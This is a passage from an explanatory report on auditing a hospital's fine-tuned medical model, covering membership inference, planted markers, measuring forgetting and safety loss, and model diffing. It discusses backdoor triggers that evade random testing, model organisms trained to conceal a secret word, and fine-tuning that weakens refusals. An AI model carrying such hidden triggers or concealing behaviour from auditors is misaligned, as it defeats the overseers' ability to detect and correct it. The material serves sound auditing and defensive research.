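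The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The two documents in each pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally predictable to the model before the stage began. The researchers randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data and held out the other.

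They then repeated the 50-billion-token stage in the original order, with the chosen documents replacing 0.135% of the tokens. Ai2's released model was the control, because it had trained on the same sequence without the inserted documents.

For each document, Banaei and colleagues calculated the gain, which is its log-likelihood per token under the new model minus that under the control. They then subtracted the gain of the held-out document from that of its inserted partner and averaged over the N pairs:

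$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\tau\left(d_i^{\text{in}}\right)-\tau\left(d_i^{\text{out}}\right)\right]$$

If an inserted paper gains 0.065 nats per token and its partner gains 0.042, the pair contributes 0.023.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once. Banaei and colleagues searched all the earlier training data for copies of these documents and removed any with a matching run of at least 40 words. The average effect was +0.0221 nats per token, so one exposure made each token about 2.2% more probable, on a geometric average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

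This effect is real but small compared with the variation between pairs, which had a standard deviation of 0.0309. With the control run as the reference model, the reference ratio had an AUC of 0.767, but it identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Training had raised the members' scores slightly as a group, so most members still scored within the normal range for non-members.

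At a prevalence of 0.2%, close to the share of training positions that the inserted documents took up, these rates give

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.038\times0.002}{0.038\times0.002+0.01\times0.998}=\frac{0.000076}{0.010056}\approx0.8\%$$

Among 100,000 documents, the test would correctly flag about 8 of the 200 members and wrongly flag 998 non-members. Precision would rise to 17% if 5% of the documents were members, and to 79% if half were.

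Most auditors would not have such a good reference model. Banaei and colleagues compared four situations:

| What the tester compares the model with | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (best of seven statistics) | 0.566 | 1.6% |
| The checkpoint from which the stage started | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| A model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| The control run | 0.767 | 3.8% |

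The loss and Min-K% had AUCs of only 0.519 and 0.527. These are lower than the best scores in OLMo-Detect, probably in part because Banaei and colleagues also matched documents on how predictable they were beforehand. The second row is the most relevant to the hospital, because the hospital's auditor may have the original model but be unable to repeat the training. The third row is optimistic for anyone who has to reconstruct the data mixture, since that model used Ai2's exact files.

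Some documents are much easier to detect than average. A single threshold for all documents depends mostly on arXiv papers, because their non-members scored highest. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, the test detected 16.5% of members overall and 52.0% of the Stack Exchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Even with the 52% detection rate, if one post in 500 were a member, only 9% of the flagged posts would be members.

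Dividing each ratio by an estimate of its noise also raised the overall rate, from 3.8% to 8.8% with one threshold and from 16.5% to 31.4% with separate thresholds. Banaei and colleagues added both refinements after settling on their original plan, so these results are more exploratory than those for the main ratio.

### Testing a collection

Averaging over many documents cancels much of the variation that makes a single document hard to judge. The standard error of the average effect over n pairs is the standard deviation divided by √n. With 13 pairs, it is 0.0309/√13, or about 0.0086. The average effect is 0.0221, which is 2.6 times the standard error.

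The number of pairs needed depends on the average effect divided by its standard deviation, which Banaei and colleagues put at 0.71. For a test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect,

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{0.71}\right)^2\approx12.3$$

which rounds up to 13 pairs. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. When the researchers repeatedly drew 13 of their actual pairs at random, the test detected training in 81% of draws.

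The test needs 14 pairs when the reference is the model trained in a different order. It needs 87 when the only reference is the starting checkpoint, because the average effect is then 0.27 of a standard deviation. Even 87 pairs are a tiny share of most collections, so an auditor may be able to show that a model was trained on a collection without being able to show that it was trained on any particular document in it.

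These numbers depend on having a suitable non-member to compare with each document. If the developer used all the hospital's psychiatric records, the auditor may find no comparable ones outside the training data. The numbers also come from a single model with a billion parameters. Every inserted document came at the start of the 4,096 tokens that the model processes at a time, both in training and in the later test, which may have made detection easier.

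### Domain spillover

The held-out documents became more probable too, although neither model had trained on them. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token on average, more than the membership effect of 0.0232 for arXiv papers inserted once. Banaei and colleagues use the term "domain spillover" for this effect, in which training on some scientific papers makes others more predictable.

The gain was largest for arXiv, which supplied about 90% of the inserted tokens, and smaller for Wikipedia pages (0.0107) and Stack Exchange posts (0.0066). This pattern suggests that the data was the main cause of the shift, although the new run also differed from Ai2's in some technical settings, which could account for part of it.

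As in the memorisation test, comparing the adapted model only with the original mixes the two effects. Subtracting the gain of a similar non-member removes most of the spillover on average. This does not work if the non-member comes from another domain, and testing more documents then makes the wrong answer look more certain. When Banaei and colleagues compared Stack Exchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that neither model had trained on, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

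Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. In their example, an auditor accuses a company of training on sensitive data, and the company discredits the auditor by showing how often the test is wrong on similar records.

Spillover is likely to be worse for the hospital. The inserted arXiv papers made up 61 million of the run's 50 billion tokens, whereas all 10 billion tokens in the hospital's corpus are clinical. After training, the model should assign a higher probability to almost any letter from the same hospital, including letters written later. The increase will also vary from letter to letter, so the auditor may need more than 87 pairs if the original model is the only reference available.

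### Timing, repetition and later training

Banaei and colleagues used saved checkpoints from both runs to track each document's effect over time. The effect was near zero until the document appeared, then jumped and faded as training continued on other text. It had fallen to 68% of its measured peak 1,000 to 2,000 training steps after the document appeared, and to 19% after 12,000 to 16,000 steps. The first measurement came, on average, about 500 steps after the document appeared, so the real decay was probably steeper.

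This fading is not visible from the final model alone, in which documents from early in the run were about as detectable as documents from late in the run. Early documents had a much larger effect at first, because the learning rate fell to zero over the stage, but that effect also had more time to fade. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps, the effect peaked at 0.0843 nats per token, and at most 21% of that remained. For those inserted after step 20,000, it peaked at 0.0217, and up to 82% remained. These two trends might not cancel out under a different learning-rate schedule, so an auditor with intermediate checkpoints should test those as well as the final model.

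Repetition makes documents much easier to detect. The average effect on arXiv papers grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32.

| Copies in the training data | Average effect (nats per token) | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

The detection rates for repeated papers are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies. At eight copies, the threshold depends on a single held-out paper.

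An auditor should score the text in the form that the model trained on. Banaei and colleagues inserted text from the LaTeX source files of some papers into the training data. The effect was about a third as large when they measured it on text extracted from PDFs of the same papers. A hospital letter could lose some of its signal in the same way if the developer's software had removed headings or replaced names before training. Scoring more of a document helps up to a point. The AUC for arXiv papers rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, and scoring the rest added almost nothing.

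The effect largely survives post-training. Banaei and colleagues put both models through Ai2's full recipe of instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. At the stage corresponding to Ai2's released assistant, 89% of the average effect remained, and the AUC had fallen from 0.767 to 0.697. However, the pairs with the largest effects often changed, and the correlation between effects before and after post-training was only 0.32. Post-training should therefore reduce the reliability of a collection test less than that of a list of suspect documents.

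### More reference models, or none

Perhaps a tester with more computing power could do better on single documents. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to run a test called LiRA. LiRA trains reference models on different random halves of a dataset, so each document is in the training data of about half the models. The tester then checks whether the target model's loss on a document is closer to the losses of the models trained on it or to those of the other models.

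With 128 reference models per test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to its size. The AUC did not rise steadily with model size: it was 0.699 at 85 million parameters but only 0.553 at about a billion. For a model with 44 million parameters, making two passes over half the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Hayes and colleagues trained their models from scratch on general web text, so these AUCs are not directly comparable with those for OLMo 2. But both experiments suggest that better reference models will not make a single exposure reliably detectable.

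Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily a test identified a document as training data and how easily they could extract its text from the model. A hospital should therefore not substitute a membership test for an extraction test, or the reverse.

In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) tested methods for detecting post-training data instead. They post-trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 2.5 million examples and set aside a random sample for comparison. The best method, a variant of Min-K%, had an average AUC of 0.558. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 on instruction-tuning examples but was close to chance on data from preference training and reinforcement learning.

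*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a different test, for auditors who can see only generated text. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a document, asks for many continuations, and measures how much of the real ending appears in each one, counting only matching runs of words of at least a certain length. If 15 of the ending's 60 words fall in such runs, the coverage is 25%. The auditor then combines the results, for instance by taking the highest, and flags the document as likely training data if the score passes a threshold.

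This method had an AUC of up to 0.64 for versions of GPT-3.5 on WikiMIA, better than an earlier method that also needed only generated text. But a blind classifier can identify nearly all the members of WikiMIA from their wording, and Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset's dates may distort the results. On the well-matched documents in WildTrace, six other methods that score the model's generated text all had average AUCs between 0.49 and 0.50. Any test on outputs also assumes that the provider does not alter them.

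### Markers planted in advance

The owner of a text can avoid many of these problems by adding something random to it before anyone trains on it. Suppose the hospital puts a random nine-digit number in its psychiatric records. An auditor later calculates the model's loss on that number and on 999 other random nine-digit numbers. If the model had not trained on the records, the chance that the real number would have the lowest loss of the 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000.

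Zhang, Das and colleagues prove the general rule. If the owner picks the marker uniformly at random from a set 𝒳, and the test counts a rank among the k lowest losses as evidence of training, then

$$\text{false-positive rate}\le\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

where |𝒳| is the number of possible markers. To see why, take any model that has had no contact with the marker. However strange its preferences, it ranks all the possible markers in some order. The owner's random choice did not depend on that order, so the chance that it falls in the first k places is at most k/|𝒳|. The auditor doesn't need to know anything about the training data, because the randomness that makes the p-value valid comes from the owner's choice.

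The marker must not affect other text that the model might train on. A random number hidden in a web page meets this requirement because people have no reason to quote it, whereas they do quote Harry Potter.

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) tested random character strings added to the end of documents. Strings were easier to detect when they were longer or appeared in more documents, although going beyond about 200 documents helped little. With the string in 256 documents, increasing the training data to 12 billion tokens made it harder to detect in a model with 70 million parameters but had almost no effect in one with 410 million.

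Wei and colleagues also found natural markers in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. The markers were hashes, which look like random strings, that people had posted on Stack Exchange. Using BLOOM's loss, they could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times in its 341 billion training tokens, and they could detect some of the longest hashes with only 12 occurrences.

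Markers may have to be repeated far more often to be detectable in smaller models trained on more text. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted invented passages into books in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. Detection was no better than chance for passages repeated 100 times, and reached an AUC of only 0.75 for 100-token passages repeated 1,000 times in a book. This model trained on about 2,300 tokens per parameter, compared with about two for BLOOM. The hospital's run has 1.25 new tokens per parameter, so its markers may need fewer copies, though neither experiment tested continued pre-training.

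Many exact copies of a passage are also easy for cleaning software to find and delete. Slightly altered copies, like those Shilov and colleagues tested, would get past a filter for exact duplicates.

Markers can also work without odd-looking strings. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, have a language model rephrase each document several times. Each time, a secret key slightly favours a different random set of words. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. For each document, the auditor then subtracts the average perplexity of the m private versions from that of the public one:

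$$d_i=\text{PPL}(\text{public}_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{PPL}(\text{private}_{i,j})$$

If the model trained on the public versions, these differences should be negative on average, and a paired t-test shows whether the average is further below zero than chance would explain. The owner has to rephrase the public version too, because language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text than to human writing. Comparing an original with its rephrasings would therefore bring back the problem of mismatched groups.

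Rastogi and colleagues tested the method by continuing to pre-train a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens that included the public versions of four benchmarks. Each benchmark question appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the text. The method's p-values ranged from 0.0007 to 0.000007. Five standard membership tests on individual questions did no better than chance.

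Unlike a test that uses a random string, this one can be unreliable if the same key shaped every public version. A model that happened to favour that key's words would favour all the public versions, and the t-test would wrongly count each document as separate evidence. Using different keys for different documents reduces this risk. Rastogi and colleagues also checked for the problem by running the test with the same public keys on text the model had not trained on. None of the six p-values was below 0.05, though one was 0.07.

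All these markers must be added before training, so they cannot be used to test a model that was already trained without them. They cannot show whether a patient's letter was in the training data if the letter carried no marker. A developer who notices a marker can remove it.

A hospital that gives its archive to an outside developer could randomise which letters it hands over, without changing their text. It would pair similar psychiatric letters and flip a coin to decide which letter in each pair to hold back. If the developer did not train on the letters it received, the model would be equally likely to favour either letter in a pair. With 13 pairs, the chance that it would favour the released letter every time is 1 in 2<sup>13</sup> (8,192), or about 0.01%. Holding back a few hundred letters would take very little from the developer's training data and would give a later auditor matched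 non-members, which are otherwise hard to find.

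## Measuring changes in behaviour against the original model

To find out whether training on certain psychiatric letters changed anything a doctor would notice in the hospital's model, an auditor has to run the original and adapted models side by side. Proof that the model trained on the letters would not show this. A behavioural change is a difference between the two models' outputs on the same inputs under the same conditions, including the prompt's layout, any worked examples or reference documents in it, the rule for picking tokens and the scoring method.

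The result of comparing a model with its original can depend on the test conditions. *MedMeta* (2026) compares Gemma, a general model, with its medical version, MedGemma, at drawing conclusions from groups of medical studies. Language models acting as judges rated MedGemma's conclusions higher when the two models had to rely on what they had learned in training, but the ratings did not differ significantly when the two models also received source material. A hospital whose model looks up a patient's records before answering should therefore test both models with the records included.

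Comparing each model's loss on general text takes the least compute. If the loss rises from 2.10 nats per token under the original model to 2.25 under the adapted one, the adapted model has forgotten some of what made that text predictable. Thede and colleagues use this difference in loss to decide what to replay. For Qwen3.5, whose original training data they did not have, the difference matched the decline in task performance less closely, especially on reasoning tasks, so an auditor also has to test both models on tasks.

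### Counting answers lost and gained

Suppose the auditor asks both models the same 1,000 medical questions, each with four options. The original model gets 700 right and the adapted model 705.

| | Adapted model right | Adapted model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 620 | 80 |
| Original model wrong | 85 | 215 |

The model lost 80 correct answers and gained 85, so its average rose by only half a percentage point even though 165 answers changed. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue for counting losses and gains separately because one fact cannot replace another. For example, 85 new correct answers about anatomy do not make up for the 80 lost ones if those include the maximum dose of a common painkiller.

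Some of the changes will be lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. A random guess is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right. The original model's 300 wrong answers therefore imply about 100 lucky ones among its 700 correct answers. With a for accuracy, they estimate the share of answers lost by chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})=\frac{0.30}{3}\times0.295\approx0.03$$

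That is about 30 questions, and the formula for gains gives the same number. Subtracting them leaves about 50 real losses and 55 real gains.

This correction may be too small. It assumes that the adapted model is no more likely to miss a question the original model guessed than any other question. If the adapted model is still guessing at random on the same questions, it will lose about 75 of the 100 correct guesses, which would explain nearly all of the 80 losses. But a model may also make the same guess twice, which would make chance changes less common. The auditor can avoid both assumptions by asking each question several times with the options in a different order, and counting a question as known only if the model gets it right every time.

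McNemar's test, a paired test, can show whether average accuracy has changed. The auditor sets aside the 835 questions on which both models were right or both were wrong. If training had no net effect, each of the other 165 would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. A split at least as uneven as 80 to 85 would then happen about 76% of the time, so that result is no evidence that average accuracy changed. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 105 would happen less than once in a thousand times.

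McNemar's test uses only the imbalance between losses and gains, so it doesn't show whether 165 changes is a lot. To judge that, the auditor needs to know how often the original model's results vary without further training. If reordering the options alone changes its outcome on 120 questions, most of the 165 changes may be ordinary instability.

### Other reasons a score can move

During continued pre-training, raising the learning rate and dropping most of the original text can both weaken old abilities, whatever the new corpus contains. A change in score is therefore not enough to show that the new corpus caused it.

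Prompt format alone can produce an apparent improvement. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they came from. They chose the best prompt for each model from up to 110 combinations of layout and worked examples, and counted a win only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy excluded zero. On medical knowledge questions without worked examples, the medical models won 9.0% of comparisons. When both models received the best prompt for the medical model, and any gain in accuracy counted as a win, the medical models won 74.2%. In one case, the two models' best layouts differed mainly in whether the word "Question" had asterisks around it or hash signs in front.

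Random variation can also cause changes in behaviour, since training runs with different seeds produce somewhat different models. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) repeated a fine-tuning experiment with five seeds. The standard deviation was 0.3 points for a general knowledge score but 2.1 points for a safety score, so a two-point change in the safety score could easily be noise.

### A control run on neutral text

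The auditor can separate these causes by training the original model again on neutral text. The control run keeps the same number of tokens, learning-rate schedule, batch size, replay and any later processing, and replaces only the corpus under study. The auditor then tests all three models with the same questions, choosing prompts for each model by the same procedure. With s for a model's score, the total change splits into two parts:

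$$s_{\text{adapted}}-s_{\text{original}}=\left(s_{\text{control}}-s_{\text{original}}\right)+\left(s_{\text{adapted}}-s_{\text{control}}\right)$$

The first part is the effect of further training on neutral text, and the second is what the corpus added.

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, ran such a control. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on German medical web pages and another on an equally large random sample of German web pages, less than 1% of which were medical. Each run covered 22.1 billion tokens in two passes. The table gives accuracy on four medical tests in German.

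| Test | Original | Random German text | Medical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 54.1% | 56.3% | 62.2% |
| Clinical knowledge | 69.1% | 75.5% | 76.6% |
| College medicine | 63.0% | 61.9% | 68.2% |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 50.2% | 53.2% | 52.6% |
| Average | 59.1% | 61.7% | 64.9% |

The model trained on the medical corpus gained 5.8 points, and the control trained on random text gained 2.6, which leaves 3.2 points for the choice of medical pages. That difference is uncertain, since its standard error would be about 2.3 points if the two models' errors were independent. A paired test on the same questions would probably be more precise.

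Which control data counts as neutral depends on the question. A control model trained on random German pages also gets practice in German, so comparing against it cannot show how much that practice helped. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding reconstructed plans and reasoning to scientific papers helped a model write, using a model trained on the plain text of the same papers as the control.

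A control run takes as much compute as the run it checks. Doll and colleagues used 64 chips for 64 hours on their medical run, or about 4,100 chip-hours. On the same hardware, one run over the hospital's 10 billion tokens would take about 1,900 chip-hours. Doing three runs on the corpus and three on neutral text would add five runs to the original, or nearly 10,000 chip-hours. If the standard deviation between seeds is σ and there are r runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/r). For a safety score as variable as the one in SafeAnchor, three runs of each kind would still leave a standard error of 1.7 points. Shorter runs take less compute, but the auditor then also needs a short run on the corpus, because a control has to follow the same schedule as the run it checks.

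### What training on plain text has changed

The same corpus can raise or lower a model's score depending on the text mixed with it. Borggren and colleagues tested the Swedish newspaper models on six tasks, including headline writing, topic labelling and quiz questions. The original 3-billion-parameter model averaged 39.7. Training on news alone reduced the average to 37.0, while adding code, English and general Swedish text raised it to 41.5. Six of the seven mixtures with replay scored higher than the original, but four did so by less than 0.4 points, a difference that another seed might reverse.

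The results depended even more on the choice of test. Full training of the 8-billion-parameter model raised its average on the six newspaper tasks from 41.6 to 44.1, but cut its average on seven general Swedish tasks from 58.7 to 45.9. The score for common-sense reasoning fell from 43.7 to 17.7. Some of the general tests were machine-translated and may measure Swedish ability badly. On a separate test of facts about Sweden, the score rose from 20.6 to 40.8. Training with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed, gave a slightly larger gain on the newspaper tasks and lost only 1.3 points on the general ones.

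Other experiments found that how much a model forgets depends on how it is trained. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) reports that training on a mixture of old and new text gave scores 0.57% lower in the new field, but 11.99% higher in the old one, than training on new text alone. Preventing forgetting may not require the original data. In one experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models*, replaying text that the model had generated itself eliminated forgetting.

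Harmon and colleagues counted lost and gained answers for nearly 30 pairs of models, on 12 benchmarks covering about 100 subjects. Only some of the pairs involved continued pre-training, such as general Qwen2.5 models and their versions for code and mathematics. These specialised models had low to moderate forgetting across most subjects and few gains outside their speciality. Larger models forgot less. Some losses were failures to answer in the expected form. For example, a code model might answer a question about a US president and then carry on writing code. Showing the model a few worked examples reduced the problem. Harmon and colleagues also sampled answers with some randomness, so some answers would have changed even if they had tested the same model twice.

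Testing only the final model can miss knowledge that it gained and then lost during training. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three assistants with LoRA on 9,171 updated Wikipedia articles. After every pass, they asked the models ten questions about each of 100 people and places. The loss kept falling, but recall of the facts rose and fell. In one model, recall peaked after the second pass and then declined. Accuracy on unrelated questions dropped after the first pass with most of the methods they tried. Penalising departures from the original model's predictions avoided this drop but also prevented most of the learning.

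Mousavi and colleagues counted a person or place as learned when average recall across the ten questions about it reached 60%. A small fluctuation in recall around that threshold can therefore look like learning followed by forgetting. But average recall was also unstable, and it collapsed when they trained the smallest model for 100 passes on the 100 main articles. An auditor with intermediate checkpoints should test several of them and not treat a falling loss as evidence that the model has learned the facts.

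Style can also change sooner than knowledge, so fluent medical prose is weak evidence of medical knowledge. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, followed eight Qwen models through 18 checkpoints each as they trained on German medical text. A language model rated their answers to open questions, and those ratings reached 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Only six models could be compared directly, and the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). All eight models gained in the judge's ratings, but only two finished above their originals on a test scored with criteria written by doctors.

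### Medical models compared with their originals

Of the ten models that Jeong and colleagues tested in 2024, four had trained on research papers or clinical guidelines, without question-and-answer sets. The table shows the number of significant differences from the original model on 13 sets of medical knowledge questions, using the best prompt for each model.

| Adapted model | No worked examples: better / tied / worse | Three worked examples: better / tied / worse |
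|---|---|---|
| Meditron-70B | 0 / 8 / 5 | 0 / 9 / 4 |
| Meditron-7B | 0 / 9 / 4 | 0 / 3 / 10 |
| BioMistral-7B | 4 / 9 / 0 | 6 / 7 / 0 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | 0 / 2 / 11 | 0 / 1 / 12 |

Only BioMistral improved on its original. Some of the losses came from the form of the answers. When Jeong and colleagues forced all the models to choose an answer letter, the medical models' overall loss rate without worked examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, though their win rate rose only from 9.0% to 16.9%. Fine-tuning each pair on the question sets showed that the medical text helped slightly, by 1.6 points on average, but it made almost no difference on questions about real clinical notes, which are closer to the hospital's use.

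More recent results are better, at least for small models. In the first of the two German studies, training on medical text raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model by 6.6 points and that of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, which started much higher, by 1.6 points. Doll and colleagues ran their random-text control only for Qwen, so they cannot tell how much of the Mistral gains came from the medical content.

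After training, Doll and colleagues merged each adapted model with its original, combining the two sets of weights to restore the ability to follow instructions. The merged 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had an accuracy of 56.5%, up from 49.7%, but it mixed languages in 207 of 216 open-ended answers, compared with 12 for the original. The accuracy score did not reveal this problem, and the Qwen model did not have it, so each merged model needs its own tests.

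### Evidence from instruction data

Many studies of forgetting train models on requests paired with answers, so their numbers may not carry over to training on plain text, but they are still useful for deciding what to test. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven assistants on legal or medical data. They used about 14,500 test items from 30 benchmarks to measure what a model can do, what it does by default and how reliably it follows instructions.

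One of these, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data, would have passed a conventional check, because its general knowledge score rose by 0.4% and its instruction-following score by 0.7%. But its measured stability across languages fell by 16.4%. Across the study, instruction tuning caused the most drift, while preference training caused less and sometimes reversed part of it. The same tests would suit the hospital's model, but its results may not follow the same pattern.

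### Refusals and truthfulness

An assistant learns to refuse dangerous requests mainly in post-training, and further training on harmless text may weaken this behaviour. There is little direct evidence about the effect of plain text. Harmon and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment by Li and Lee in which continued pre-training damaged assistants' capabilities and alignment (their training to behave safely and helpfully) and changed how they wrote. The German models' need for merging is also consistent with such damage. A model that no longer responds to requests as an assistant may also refuse fewer of them, but this is an inference because Doll and colleagues did not test refusals.

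The evidence from instruction data is much stronger. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two assistants on 3,000 random examples from a harmless instruction dataset. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B, and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training Qwen on the examples with the largest gradients raised the rate to 18.4%, compared with 5.8% for examples near the median. Many of the large-gradient examples called for a very short answer where the assistant would normally write at length. Terse clinical notes also differ from an assistant's usual writing, so they might have a similar effect, but Bach and colleagues did not test plain text.

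Truthfulness also varied with the training examples. In a related experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.2% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, after training on examples with small gradients. It scored 42.5% after training on examples with gradients near the median size.

Guo and colleagues report a much larger decline. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal tasks, then code, with 5,000 examples of each. A safety score that averages refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6, while general knowledge fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. When they mixed 10% safety examples into the training data, the safety score fell only to 64.8. The starting score of 91.4 is surprisingly high, because truthfulness would have to be at least 74% even if the other two parts were perfect. The two papers may score TruthfulQA differently, but I still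 trust the direction of this fall more than its size.

 

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the loss of safety during fine-tuning as ordinary forgetting. Assistants they fine-tuned on harmless mathematics, film-review or coding data complied with harmful requests more often than before. The best remedy they tested resembled replay. During fine-tuning, they also trained the model on stored dangerous requests to match the original assistant's responses.

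The auditor can test refusals with the same paired method as factual answers. Suppose the original hospital assistant refuses 196 of 200 dangerous requests and the adapted one refuses 180, with 18 refusals lost and two gained. A split that uneven would happen by chance about four times in 10,000. The auditor should also read the answers, because a model that responds to a dangerous request with a page of irrelevant clinical notes has neither refused nor helped. The test also needs harmless clinical questions, since a model could score perfectly on dangerous requests by refusing everything. The auditor again needs the control run on neutral text to find out whether the clinical content caused the loss.

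### Rare and triggered behaviour

Suppose the auditor asks the adapted model 1,000 questions, chosen at random from those doctors ask, and finds no dangerous answers. By the rule used for a clean sample of documents, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 such questions would get a dangerous answer. If doctors ask 10,000 questions a day, that could still mean up to 30 dangerous answers a day.

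This limit applies only to the kind of questions the auditor sampled. A limit based on questions from one ward does not apply to another ward, and asking the same question 1,000 times tests only that question.

A clean result also does not show that training left the failure rate unchanged. If the rate rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the adapted model would still have a 37% chance of answering 1,000 questions without a failure. Comparing token probabilities can reveal such a rise sooner. Suppose the original model gives a tenfold overdose a probability of 0.00001 after a particular prompt, and the adapted model gives it 0.0005. One comparison shows the fiftyfold increase, whereas 1,000 sampled answers to that prompt would have a 61% chance of not containing the error. But the auditor has to specify the dangerous wording in advance.

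Random questions are almost useless for finding a behaviour that depends on a trigger, such as the one that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents. If the trigger appears in one question in a million, an auditor would need about three million questions for a 95% chance of including it. An attacker can also choose a phrase that doctors would never type, and then no number of ordinary questions would reveal the behaviour. Guessing the phrase is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>15</sup> sequences of just three tokens.

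## Finding changes nobody thought to test for

If the hospital's model now gets antibiotic doses wrong, an auditor who asks it 1,000 other medical questions will not find out. Model diffing is a way to look for such changes without a list of questions. The auditor runs the original and adapted models on the same text, finds where they differ most and works out what those differences have in common. This gives the auditor a list of leads, such as "something about chocolate" or "shorter answers", each of which still has to be checked with a paired test of the two models.

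Researchers usually test these methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known peculiarity, such as belief in a false fact. A method succeeds if an investigator who doesn't know the peculiarity can identify it from the method's output. The investigator is usually a language model agent, which can form a theory, prompt the models from before and after training, and revise the theory.

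### Averaging the change in activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even when it is processing text about something else. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

1. Run the first five tokens of 10,000 passages of ordinary text through both models.
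2. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. Average the differences separately for each of the five positions.
3. Decode each average into words. One technique passes it through the model's final step, which normally turns activations into token scores. Another inserts it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and records which token comes out.
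4. Add a scaled-up version of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests. Researchers call this steering.

For position j and N passages, the average is

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{n,j}-h^{\text{original}}_{n,j}\right)$$

where h stands for the activations. Averaging cancels most of what varies between passages and keeps what training changed everywhere, and steering then exaggerates it. When Minder and colleagues steered a model that had trained on false advice about baking, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced a heading about a cake-baking method.

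The tests covered 33 model organisms with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, which a language model had written for the purpose. The others gave harmful advice, expressed a love of cats or concealed a secret word. An agent based on GPT-5 received the decoded tokens and the steered answers, and could send five more prompts to both models. The agent then described the training, and another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 typically meant that the agent had identified the general subject.

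The agent scored at least 2 on 91% of the organisms. An agent that saw only normal answers did so on 39%, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to recover. The agent scored 4 or more on only 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the agent without the activation differences.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by favouring cake in every context. When they replaced this part of the activations with the original model's values, the loss rose on the training documents. On ordinary text, it fell in two of the three models they tested, as expected if this bias helps only on the training data. The trace therefore depends on the documents having something in common.

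### Diff Mining

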